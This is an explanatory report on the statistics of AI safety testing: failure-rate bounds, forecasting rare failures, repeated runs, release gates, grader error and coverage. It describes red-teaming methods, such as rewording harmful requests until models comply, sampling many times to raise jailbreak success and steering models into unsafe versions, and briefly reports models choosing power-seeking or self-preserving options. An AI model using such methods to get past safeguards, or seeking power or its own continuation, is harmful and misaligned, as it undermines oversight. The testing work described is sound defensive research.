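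*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the formula to safety tests, but cautions that putting the effective sample size into the usual calculation gives only a rough approximation. The formula describes how much an average varies, not the exact chance of seeing no failures.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought this kind of correction into the testing of language models. He treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger imaginary set, so he can calculate how much the score would vary with a different sample. When questions come in groups, he calculates the uncertainty from the groups. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the corrected margin of error was 3.05 times the simple one. The design effect is the square of that ratio, so each question gave about a ninth as much information as an independent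 one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

Later studies have found larger effects, and some very small ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests advice on industrial maintenance, with about 45 questions generated from each underlying rule. The correlation between questions from the same rule averaged 0.896, which gives a design effect of about 40. The test's roughly 5,000 questions were therefore worth about 130 independent ones, and the margin of error on a score of 75% grew from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5.

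*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) instead compared pairs of models on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, grouping its questions into 14 subjects. For most of the nine pairs, the correlation within subjects was tiny, but each subject has about 859 questions, so even a correlation of 0.001 nearly doubles the number of questions needed. The median design effect was 1.88. Two pairs had design effects of 6.7 and 31.5 because most of the difference between the models came from a few subjects.

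When a suite has no failures, testers cannot measure the correlation from its results, because every result is the same. They have to take a value from elsewhere. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested whether earlier results can supply it, using GSM-Symbolic, a set of mathematics problems built from templates. The standard deviation of the scores was 9.2 percentage points for 100 problems drawn from ten templates and 2.7 for 100 problems drawn from a hundred. Using pilot data on other questions, Qiu predicted that the ratio of the two standard deviations would be 3.49, and the actual ratio was 3.52. Those are medians over 20 ways of dividing the data, and single predictions were off by up to 16%.

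Qiu also tried this on SWE-bench Verified, where many of the programming tasks come from the same code repository. Results from ten systems predicted the typical ratio for 119 others to within 3%, and results from only three predicted it nearly as well. These tests measure ability, and failures on them are common. It is still unclear whether the correlation among rare safety failures is equally predictable. A cautious retailer without earlier results could assume perfect correlation within each template and count each template once, which reduces its 1,000 clean cases to 100 and gives a limit of 3% on the failure rate.

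Running the same case several times also creates a group of related results. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* says Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 test prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were worse than the refusal. Dividing four by 328 gives a share of prompts, while dividing four by 1,640 would compare a count of prompts with a count of responses. Neither gives the rate at which users would receive a harmful response.

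Grading errors weaken the evidence further, because a failure that the grader misses counts as a pass. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) compared an automated grader with a person's judgement of 200 responses. The grader caught 76% of the failures the person identified. With a grader like that, the upper limit on the failure rate after 1,000 clean runs rises from 0.3% to about 0.4%. The increase is this small only if the grader misses failures at random. If it never detects a certain kind of failure, no number of runs will reveal it.

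### Rates too low to show by testing

Engineers of safety-critical systems faced this problem long before language models. A common target for civil aircraft is at most one failure of the most dangerous kind per billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that testing cannot support claims that a program will average a billion hours between failures. It shows that if the only evidence is that a program has run for some time without failing, there is only an even chance that it will run for that long again without failing. A thousand hours without failure therefore give only an even chance of another thousand.

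Ricky Butler and George Finelli came to a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also examined a proposal to avoid such long tests by having several teams write separate versions of a program and having the system follow the majority. If the versions failed independently, moderate reliability in each would give very high reliability overall. But engineers would need equally long tests to show that the versions fail independently at such low rates.

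Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the argument to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American road accidents killed about 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving fleet was at least as safe, a company would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

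Language models are easier to test in one respect, since developers can run thousands of copies at once. The 500 programming tasks mentioned earlier cost $225 to run, or 45 cents each, and at that price three million runs would cost $1.35 million. A large AI company could afford this, but it would have more trouble finding three million independent and realistic conversations and grading them reliably. It would also have to repeat the work for each new version, because a clean record for one version does not automatically apply to the next.

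A gradual release can supply some of the missing evidence. If the new version handles 1% of a million daily uses, it gets 10,000 realistic cases a day. Reaching three million cases would still take 300 days, and customers would suffer the failures.

Very low failure rates may still be possible, but testing the whole system is a poor way to show them. The retailer could put a rule in its payment software that no refund may exceed the price of the order. Programmers can check that rule by reading a few lines of code, and it makes a $400 refund on a $40 kettle impossible whatever the model writes. A similar rule against bad medical advice is much harder to write.

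### Forecasting from the worst cases observed

Some researchers think they can learn more from each test case if they look beyond whether it passed or failed. Two prompts may both pass, although one would fail once in a thousand runs and the other once in a billion. The prompts with the highest failure probability, *p*, give some indication of how bad the worst prompt in a much larger collection might be.

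Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a forecasting method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate *p* for each prompt in a test set, take the ten highest values and calculate −log(−log *p*) for each. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for events such as record floods, these values should under fairly general conditions lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. They fit the line and extend it to sets of prompts too large to test.

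In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log *p* for the worst prompt by the same factor. Suppose that in a set of 1,000 prompts the tenth worst fails once in a million runs and the worst fails once in 10,000. In base 10, −log *p* falls from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. For the worst of 10,000 prompts it should be about 2.7, or one failure in about 460 runs, and for the worst of 100,000 about 1.8, or one failure in about 60. One run of each of the original 1,000 prompts would very probably have shown no failures.

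To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all asking how to make it. They made forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 prompts and compared each forecast with the result for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these experiments they measured the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, because they could calculate it without generating thousands of replies.

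The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, rising to 86% when 900 prompts were used to forecast for 90,000. The average error was still 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. The errors were small in absolute terms because most of the probabilities were tiny. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a system look safer than it is. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

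A smaller experiment came closer to ordinary testing. The researchers generated at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and checked whether they contained a keyword that suggested useful instructions. The method's average error was a factor of only about 1.5. It correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of its runs. It also forecast well how often an assistant would choose options that gave it more power or kept it running, although only on multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect what a model does when it can act freely.

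The method needs accurate estimates of *p*, which take many samples when *p* is small. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed by using importance sampling. They change the model's internal activity as it writes, creating an unsafe version that produces harmful replies much more often. They then weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The average weight over all replies, counting harmless ones as zero, estimates *p* for the original model.

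Suppose the original gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 runs and the unsafe version gives one in every two. Among 500 replies from the unsafe version, about 250 will be harmful, with an average weight of 0.0002. These weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original's failure rate. 500 runs of the original would most likely have produced no harmful replies. In the researchers' experiments, the technique matched the results of direct sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples.

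The same experiments show that a single pass can be very misleading. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five models with safety training. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its most likely reply to each. When it replied 10,000 times to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

Wording mattered just as much. The researchers had another model rewrite the requests without trying to make them more effective. When they asked the model Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, its estimated chance of a harmful reply was about one in a million, but for one rewrite of that request it was 19%. If a suite contains only one wording of a request, its result may be very weak evidence of how the model responds to other wordings.

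Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst case among unseen requests, and report that the predictions were reliable. They took 7,725 rewrites of 309 requests, estimated the risk from a random 30% and compared the prediction with the other 70%. This test was easier than it sounds because each request had 25 rewrites, so for nearly every rewrite in the second group, the first group contained other rewrites of the same request. The second group was also little more than twice the size of the first. Keeping all the rewrites of some requests out of the first group would have made the test harder.

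Both methods need far fewer runs than the three million in the example above, but they rely on stronger assumptions. Jones and colleagues assume that the prompts in testing and in use come from the same population, though they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may find new uses for it. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the tests. They expect the line to continue beyond that, but they have not checked. A retailer that tests 1,000 conversations and serves a million a day passes that ratio on its second day.

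The ten worst prompts can also reveal a trend only among the kinds of failure they contain. Suppose one conversation in 50,000 involves an order with two delivery addresses, and the assistant always sends the refund to the wrong person. A test set of 1,000 conversations has a 98% chance of containing no such order. The other prompts would give no sign of the problem, and the forecast could be too low while looking very precise. The zero-failure limit of 0.3% is much looser, but it remains valid because it does not depend on how failures are distributed among the prompts.

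A forecast is therefore more useful as a warning than as reassurance. A forecast that a prompt will break the model in half of its runs gives developers a good reason to fix the problem before release, but a forecast of very low risk is no substitute for the runs they did not make. The retailer could use Jones and colleagues' method by running each of its 1,000 cases 100 times. It could not use Angell and colleagues' importance sampling on a model that another company hosts, because the technique requires access to the model's internal workings. Angell and colleagues also tested only single replies from fairly small models, so it is still unknown whether the technique works for an agent that takes twenty steps and calls several tools.

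## Repeated runs and telling a regression from chance

If the refund assistant fails a test case one time in ten, a single run will usually pass. Three runs have a 27% chance of including a failure (1 − 0.9³), and it takes 29 runs to raise that chance to 95%. In *Statement 26*, part of the Australian government's standard for AI, the Digital Transformation Agency says testers may have to repeat a case several times and set a threshold for passing, but it doesn't specify how many runs.

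### More cases or more runs of each

Every repeat costs money that could have paid for a new case. Suppose the assistant fails half the time on 4% of the retailer's conversations and never on the rest, for an overall failure rate of 2%. The retailer can afford 1,000 runs. If it draws 1,000 conversations at random and runs each once, its estimate will typically be off by about 0.4 percentage points. If it draws 100 and runs each ten times, the typical error is about 1 point, because it has tested only a tenth as many conversations. To estimate a failure rate, the retailer should run as many different cases as it can afford, once each.

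*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of chance variation in a score: the model may answer the same question differently in another run, and the testers might have drawn different questions. Testers who care only about one particular set of questions can ignore the second source. Wang thinks this situation is rare in tests of ability, which use questions as a sample of something broader, but it is normal for a regression suite. The retailer wants to know whether the assistant still withholds the refund on the late kettle, and it can find out only by running that case more times.

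Studies of human ratings also disagree about whether to use a fixed budget for more items or more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating a set of documents once gave more stable results than rating half as many twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2026) found that even five to ten responses per item were too few for many common measures. Its 2024 version reported that using a fixed budget for fewer items, with as many as 100 responses each, can make a comparison of two models more reproducible. The best split evidently depends on the measure, and neither study examined rare safety failures.

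### The chance that every run passes

Pass^k is the probability that all *k* runs of a case pass. If the runs are independent and each passes with probability *q*, pass^k is *q*^*k*. A case that passes 90% of the time then has a pass^3 of 73% and a pass^10 of 35%.

A suite's pass^k is the average over its cases, and it depends on how the failures are spread across them. Suppose two assistants both pass 90% of their runs. The first fails each case a tenth of the time, so its pass^10 is 35%. The second always fails a tenth of the cases and always passes the rest, so its pass^10 is 90%. Running each case once will expose the second assistant's fault, but the first assistant's developers may see a different set of failures each time they run the suite.

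Developers can estimate pass^k from more than *k* runs by calculating the share of possible groups of *k* runs that contain no failure. If nine out of ten runs pass, 84 of the 120 possible groups of three contain no failure, so the estimated pass^3 is 70%.

A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* runs passes. It suits a programming tool that can write several versions of a program and keep one that works, but not an assistant that issues refunds, because the retailer can't discard a run in which the assistant has already paid a thief.

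### Experiments with repeated runs

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how often a model's response to a harmful request changes between runs. He gave 876 such requests to four fairly small open models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. Each model answered each request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses tokens). A language model then graded each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label.

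For Llama 3.1 8B, with the larger Llama 3.1 70B as grader, Larsen took the most common of the 20 labels as the right one and checked how often fewer runs would have produced it. One run did so 92.5% of the time, three runs 95.1% and ten runs 97.8%. Temperature made a large difference. A single run agreed with the majority of five at the same temperature 98.7% of the time at the lowest setting and 90.3% at the highest. Larsen recommends at least three runs per prompt, and ten or more for decisions about deployment.

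A single run can agree with the majority label and still miss a rare failure. If a model refuses a request in 18 of 20 runs and complies in the other two, the majority label is "refusal", and any run in which it refuses counts as correct. Taking a majority vote makes such failures harder to see. When a case fails in one run in ten, a single run shows the failure 10% of the time, a majority vote of three runs shows it 2.8% of the time, and a majority vote of ten shows it about once in 7,000 attempts. A safety test should therefore count every failure.

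In Larsen's results, 454 combinations of model and request produced full compliance at least once in 20 runs. For half of them, an attacker would need no more than about two attempts on average.

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) compared shallow and deep testing on about 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies. Four models, including GPT-4o, answered each prompt three times and then 100 times at temperature zero, and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers. Gemma 3n E4B and GPT-OSS-20B had almost equal safety scores in the shallow test, 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1, but in the deep test Gemma failed in 19.5% of runs and GPT-OSS in 7.8%.

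The number of runs can't explain this gap, though Broadwater concludes that shallow testing can hide large differences between models. More runs make an average more precise but don't tend to raise it. The shallow score gives half marks to a response that neither refuses nor does clear harm, so a score of 0.978 means that at most 4.4% of responses failed. If Gemma's true failure rate on these prompts were 19.5%, 270 runs would almost never produce so few failures. Something else must have differed between the two tests, perhaps the grading.

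In a companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), Broadwater reports failure rates for the same four models when each of about 225 prompts was run three times. Three models failed in roughly 7–11% of runs and the fourth in 31.9%, so even three runs per prompt separated the worst model from the others. But three runs were too few to identify the risky prompts. No failure appeared in 81.7% of the combinations of model and prompt, and for most combinations the estimated failure rate settled only after 20 to 50 runs.

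Broadwater and Broadwater distinguished how often a model fails from how many prompts can make it fail. They ran 5,694 AIR-BENCH prompts five times each and then, separately, 150 times each, again with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. The failure rate of Qwen 2.5 7B changed little, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts that failed at least once doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Gemma's failure rate was 0.63% both times, while its count of failing prompts rose from 84 to 290. Five runs were enough to estimate how often the models failed, but they missed at least half of the prompts on which the models could fail.

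Running every prompt 150 times took about 854,000 runs per model, so the researchers looked for a way to find the hidden failures with fewer runs. They trained a program on the results of the first five runs to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. The top tenth of its ranking contained 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7% of Gemma's, while random selection would find 10%. For Qwen, a much simpler method that prioritised prompts closely resembling ones that had already failed found 24%. If the assistant once pays a refund to a stranger, the retailer should spend its next runs on other requests made on someone else's behalf. It should not treat a low ranking as evidence of safety, since most of the hidden failures lay outside the top tenth.

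A team can afford to repeat single-prompt tests far more times than complex agent runs. Broadwater puts the cost of running 225 single prompts 50 times each at $0.95 per model, including grading. *AgentAssay* assumes $5–15 for one complex run of an agent on a leading model. At that price, running 50 cases 100 times each costs $25,000–75,000, and the developers may have to repeat those runs after the next change.

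### Release gates

Suppose the retailer runs 200 regression cases once each and blocks any version that fails one. If each case passes 99.5% of the time, a version identical to the last one has only a 37% chance of passing them all. Developers who face this gate every week will soon ignore it or rerun the suite until the version passes.

The retailer can keep the zero-failure rule for a few grave cases, such as paying a refund to someone else's account. If there are ten such cases and each is run 20 times, an assistant that fails one run in 200 on average still has a 63% chance of being blocked. Blocking it is right, because one failure in 200 is too many for cases this grave. Once the developers have reduced the rate to one in 10,000, the assistant will pass 98% of the time. The rule works best where code can check the result. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* points to software testing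 methods that check properties which should hold in every run. "No refund exceeds the price of the order" is one such property.

For the other cases, the retailer has to balance false alarms against missed regressions. The table compares six rules for 200 cases that normally pass 99.5% of the time. The last column gives the chance that the gate catches one particular case that now fails 20% of its runs.

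| Rule for each case | Total runs | Unchanged version passes | Gate catches the deteriorated case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, which must pass | 200 | 37% | 20% |
| One run; if it fails, a second run decides | about 201 | 99.5% | 4% |
| One run; if it fails, 20 more must all pass | about 220 | 91% | 20% |
| Ten runs, at most one failure | 2,000 | 80% | 62% |
| Ten runs, at most two failures | 2,000 | 99.7% | 32% |
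| 30 runs, at most two failures | 6,000 | 91% | 96% |

Programmers have reason to distrust a single test failure. *AgentAssay* cites research in which 2–16% of test failures in large software projects were flaky. Automatic reruns, the second rule in the table, nearly eliminate these false alarms with almost no extra compute, but they can also hide real regressions because a case passes if either run does. A case that now fails half the time would still pass 75% of the time, even though customers get only the first run and would see it fail half the time.

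A rerun is more useful if it adds evidence instead of replacing it. Under the third rule, a failure triggers 20 more runs, and the version passes only if all 20 pass. An unchanged suite of 200 cases produces about one failure each time, so this adds only about 20 runs. The rule greatly reduces false alarms without hiding the deteriorated case. But it misses a deteriorated case that happens to pass its first run, and to catch that the retailer needs more runs of every case.

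Thresholds for each case should state the number of runs as well as a percentage. With a 90% threshold, all runs must pass if there are five, but one can fail if there are ten. Developers should also pool a version's runs before applying the threshold. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) compared two ways of using 128 runs to decide whether a model's pass rate on a prompt was below a cut-off. Calculating one pass rate from all 128 runs gave more reproducible verdicts than splitting them into four blocks of 32 and requiring all four to agree.

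*AgentAssay* adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for results that are compatible with both a pass and a fail. It also uses a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is clear. Suppose a 2% failure rate is acceptable and 10% is not. Each failure is five times as likely under the bad rate, so it multiplies the odds of a regression by 5. Each pass multiplies them by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92. If the developers accept a 5% risk of blocking a good version and a 10% risk of releasing a bad one, they block the release when the product of these factors reaches 18 and approve it when the product falls to 0.105. Two failures in the first five runs are enough to block the version, and 27 passes in a row are enough to approve it.

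In experiments by the tool's author, sequential testing cut the number of runs by 78% from a high starting point. *AgentAssay* gives about 100 runs per case as the fixed number needed to detect a fall of 10 percentage points in the pass rate. That is about right for a fall from 90% to 80% if the developers already know the old version's pass rate. If they have to measure it too, they need a little over 200 runs of each version.

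### Comparing two versions on the same cases

Gates on single cases may miss a small deterioration spread over many of them. Say the old version passes 400 of 500 ordinary cases and the new one passes 385, a fall from 80% to 77%. If the developers treat these as results from two unrelated sets of cases, chance alone would produce a fall at least this large about 12% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a fall at the usual 5% significance level, they would need

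*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03²

or about 2,900 runs of each version.

They can do much better by comparing the versions case by case. The 500 pairs of results might look like this:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 375 | 25 |
| Old version fails | 10 | 90 |

The 465 cases on which the versions agree don't show which is better. Of the 35 that flipped, 25 went from pass to fail. If the new version were no worse, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of 25 or more heads in 35 tosses is 0.8%, so the fall is probably real. If 65 cases had got worse and 50 had got better, the totals would still be 400 and 385, but chance would produce a fall at least that large about 10% of the time.

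This is a version of McNemar's test, published in 1947. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) adapted it to check whether a model has deteriorated after engineers make it cheaper to run, for example by storing its numbers less precisely. With enough questions, the test could confirm a fall in accuracy of only 0.3%. They calculate that in a typical comparison, where half the answers are right and a tenth of all answers flip between right and wrong, ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2.

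Their formula also gives the number of cases a paired comparison needs, which is about 6.2 × *f*/*d*² for an 80% chance of detecting a fall *d* when a share *f* of the cases flips. With 10% flips and a fall of 3 percentage points, that is roughly 690 cases. Kübler and colleagues test only for deterioration, which takes fewer cases than testing for a change in either direction. An unpaired test for deterioration alone would still need about 2,300 runs of each version.

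Some flips occur only because the same version can pass a case on one run and fail it on the next. Averaging several runs of each case removes much of this noise. Wang calculated this effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one run per problem, two typical models must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant in an unpaired comparison. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaged runs to between 2 and 4.

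Kübler and colleagues recommend removing questions that are unlikely to flip, since these questions make the test more expensive to run without adding information about the difference. They cut MMLU-Pro almost in half and kept most of the questions that flipped. This is sensible for detecting a change in an average, but a safety suite should keep some questions that are unlikely to flip. The retailer, for example, keeps the case in which the assistant has always refused to give out a customer's address, because a flip would be so serious. McNemar's test, like a total count of cases, ignores severity. The paired comparison should therefore supplement the zero-failure rule for grave cases.

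*AgentAssay* tries to get more information from each run by comparing how the agent behaved as well as whether it passed. It turns the agent's choice of tools, the length of its reasoning and the structure of its output into a set of numbers called a fingerprint. In the paper's experiments, fingerprints detected 86% of regressions, while pass and fail results alone detected none. But a changed fingerprint doesn't necessarily mean the agent has become less safe. For example, an assistant that starts reading the refund policy before looking up the order may be just as safe as before. Fingerprints are therefore useful for deciding which cases need more runs, but a changed fingerprint alone is a poor reason to block a release.

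### Errors by the grader

Some apparent regressions are grader errors. If the grader wrongly fails 1% of good runs, a flawless assistant is as likely to pass a zero-failure gate as an assistant that fails 1% of runs under a perfect grader. A grader that misses failures lets bad versions through.

Both errors make a real change harder to see. If the true failure rate is *p*, the grader catches a share *s* of the failures and wrongly fails a share *e* of the good runs, the measured failure rate is

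*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *e*

Suppose the grader catches 76% of failures, as Broadwater and Broadwater found their grader did, and wrongly fails 1% of good runs. If a new version doubles the true failure rate from 1% to 2%, the measured rate rises only from about 1.8% to 2.5%. The retailer needs more runs to detect this smaller difference.

Developers should measure these error rates on the kind of responses their own suite produces. In the check by Broadwater and Broadwater, a person judged 104 of 200 responses acceptable, and the grader wrongly failed 17 of them, or 16%. The grader can't have been wrong that often in the main experiment, where it failed only 0.63% of Gemma's responses. The 200 responses probably included a much larger share of difficult responses than usual.

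A change of grader can look like a change in the system. Larsen had two models grade the same 35,005 responses. Llama 3.1 70B labeled 1,955 of them as full compliance, and Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled 2,915, or 49% more. A team that upgraded its grader and its assistant in the same week could mistake such a difference for a serious regression in the assistant. To avoid this, it should save the old version's responses and regrade them with the new grader.

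A grader can also give identical responses different labels. Larsen found 154 requests to which Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses at temperature zero. For nine of those requests, the grader, Claude 3.5 Haiku, didn't give all five responses the same label. Larsen thinks the grader's temperature setting probably contributed, and that setting is easy to change.

Paired comparison reduces the work of checking the grader by hand. In the example of 500 cases, an expert can read 70 conversations, two for each of the 35 flips, instead of all 1,000. The expert should also read a random sample of cases that both versions passed. If the grader never detects that the assistant has revealed an address, both versions will pass that case and it won't appear among the flips.

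## How coverage is judged

A coverage percentage means little without the list it was measured against, because a suite can cover everything on one list and very little on another. The retailer's 200 test cases might make the refund assistant use all of its tools, for 100% coverage of tools, yet include no customer who writes in Spanish.

*AgentAssay* proposes five such percentages for agents. Three measure the share of tools that the suite makes the agent call, the share of tool settings it tries near their highest and lowest values, and the share of language models it tests out of those the agent should support. The other two measure coverage of sequences of steps and of situations an agent can be in, which have no natural total because a conversation can continue in endless ways. For situations, *AgentAssay* uses the formula 1 − *e*^(−*n*/*λ*), where *n* is the number of distinct situations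 seen and *λ* is the number developers expect for that sort of agent. Fifty situations give 63% coverage if *λ* is 50, and 39% if it is 100.

Four other measures are more useful for safety. Developers can count how many listed risks have test cases, how many combinations of conditions appear in the cases, how many deliberately introduced faults the suite detects, or how many new kinds of failure still appear in real sessions.

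### Risks and documented claims

The simplest measure of coverage is a table with a row for each risk. The retailer draws the risks from its policies, past complaints and the law, weights each one by severity, and counts the cases that test it.

| Risk | Severity weight | Test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Refund paid to the wrong person | 10 | 0 |
| One customer's details given to another | 10 | 12 |
| Refund larger than the price | 5 | 40 |
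| Refund that breaks the policy | 3 | 70 |
| Refund refused to a customer who is owed it | 3 | 60 |
| Rude reply | 1 | 18 |

The suite covers five of the six risks, or 83%. Weighted by severity, it covers 22 points out of 32, or 69%. The weighted figure is better because it reflects how serious the missing risk is, but the weights are a matter of judgement. If the retailer assigned a weight of 30 to the missing risk, refunding the wrong person, the same suite would score 42%. The retailer should also list the serious risks that have no test, so that they remain visible whatever weights it chooses.

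Minimums per risk, like those in the Chinese standard, set how many test cases each row of such a table needs. Neither the minimum nor the percentage accounts for risks missing from the list. A row can also appear to have enough cases when some of them test something else.

*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) measured how often that second problem occurs. It took its list from the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the documents in which the developers describe how each model behaves and how it was tested. The study covered three areas: self-harm and mental health, violent and other harmful content, and bias. A program extracted 178 candidate statements, and three of the researchers agreed that 56 of them were claims about safety.

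Only 29 of the 56 claims could be tested by sending the model a prompt. Of the other 27 claims, 18 concerned internal behaviour or a test that outsiders could not repeat, six concerned one component in isolation, such as a filter, and three were too vague for any reply to confirm or contradict. Prompts could test 20 of the 31 claims in the Claude card but only nine of the 25 in the GPT-5.5 card.

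The researchers then searched SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark of 440 unsafe requests, for tests of the 29 claims. They selected 97 prompts that a model ought to refuse, all in the three areas. They linked a prompt to a claim only if at least two of the three researchers agreed that the model's reply would be evidence about that claim.

By this standard, 12 of the 29 claims had no test. Of the 11 claims that a model refuses something, 9 had at least one prompt, and the other two both concerned GPT-5.5 and harmful or violent content. A refusal could not settle the remaining 18 claims, for instance because they concerned how supportive or accurate a reply is, and 10 of these had no prompt. This gap is partly a result of choosing only prompts that call for a refusal, but many safety benchmarks consist of such prompts, so their users probably have the same gap.

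Some claims also need an unusual pass rule. One system card states that models will "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts" even without elaborate jailbreaks, so a test in which the model complies is consistent with the claim.

Both models refused more than 95% of the original prompts. A program then made 1,836 variants to test whether the models would still refuse when the wording changed. It swapped words for near-synonyms, paraphrased, added or deleted adjectives and adverbs, changed "I" to "a person", or replaced one social group with another. Three automated graders voted on each reply and flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original request but complied with the variant.

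People checked the 312 cases and confirmed that the model had complied with a harmful request in 19. In 159 cases, the rewording had removed the harmful intent, so the model was right to answer. The checkers could not agree on the intent in another 18. Of the remaining 135 replies, 94 did not really comply, and the checkers were unsure or disagreed about 22.

Most reworded prompts kept their harmful intent. In a separate sample of 150 variants, 89% did, compared with 28% of the flagged variants. The flagged share is lower because a well-behaved model answers variants that have become harmless, and those answers are then flagged as failures. Developers may therefore find that nine in ten of a random sample of their generated cases are valid even though most of their apparent failures are not, so they need to check the failures as well.

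The 19 confirmed cases contradicted six of the nine tested refusal claims. In one, Claude refused to list slurs against one racial group but listed slurs against another when the request was reworded, and did so again in four more runs. Moshood and colleagues count this against a claim that the model "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". The system card makes that claim about the model's answers on one bias benchmark, so Anthropic could reasonably reply that the researchers had read it too broadly. The researchers agreed only moderately on which claims a failed refusal could contradict. People checked only the replies that the automated graders had flagged, so there may have been more than 19 real failures.

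Following this study, the retailer can write down why each case tests the risk in its row and have a second person confirm the reason. It can also use the study's labels, marking a row "not covered" if it has no valid case and "no counterexample observed" if all its cases pass. Moshood and colleagues never mark a claim as verified.

### Combinations of conditions

Some failures appear only when certain conditions occur together. The assistant may handle both late orders and Spanish messages correctly, but misapply the policy when a customer writes in Spanish about a late order. A risk table would not show that the test suite lacks this case.

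To measure coverage of combinations, testers list the factors that might matter and a few values for each. Three factors with two values each give eight combinations, but four cases are enough to include every pair of values.

| Case | Writer | Order | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer | In time | English |
| 2 | Customer | Late | Spanish |
| 3 | Someone else | In time | Spanish |
| 4 | Someone else | Late | English |

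Any two columns contain all four possible pairs. If late orders in Spanish cause a failure whoever is writing, case 2 can reveal it.

The saving grows quickly. Five factors with four values each have 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. There are ten ways to choose two factors and 16 pairs of values for each choice, which makes 160 pairs. Each case contains ten of these pairs, so a suite needs at least 16 cases to cover them all, and a known arrangement of 16 cases contains every pair exactly once. A suite that contains every pair at least once is called a covering array. Lanus and Freeman state in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* that the size of a covering array grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors, so a few more factors add few cases.

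Lanus and Freeman define *t*-way coverage as the share of all possible combinations of *t* values that appear in a suite. The 16 cases have 100% two-way coverage, but their three-way coverage is 25%, because they contain 160 of the 640 possible combinations of three values. Covering all 640 takes 64 cases.

A much larger suite can cover fewer pairs. If the retailer writes 200 cases, all in English, the language factor never changes. Four of the ten pairs of factors involve language, and for each of these the suite can include at most 4 of the 16 pairs of values. It therefore misses at least 48 of the 160 pairs of values, so its coverage is at most 70%. Choosing each value at random with equal probability would almost certainly cover every pair in 200 cases, and would cover about 64% of them in 16.

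Conversations sampled at random from real use are not random in that sense, because some values are rare. If 2% of conversations are in Spanish and, independently, 2% are about an order shipped in two parcels, one conversation in 2,500 meets both conditions. A sample of 200 has about an 8% chance of including one.

The main evidence for testing pairs of factors comes from ordinary software. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Richard Kuhn of NIST and two colleagues studied failure reports from medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. One or two factors were enough to trigger about 70% of the failures in the web server and 97% in the medical devices, and no failure in any of the systems needed more than six.

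AI systems may not behave this way. A conventional program fails on a combination because a programmer wrote a condition involving those few factors. A language model computes its reply from every word of the input, so the same two factors may cause a failure with one message but not with another.

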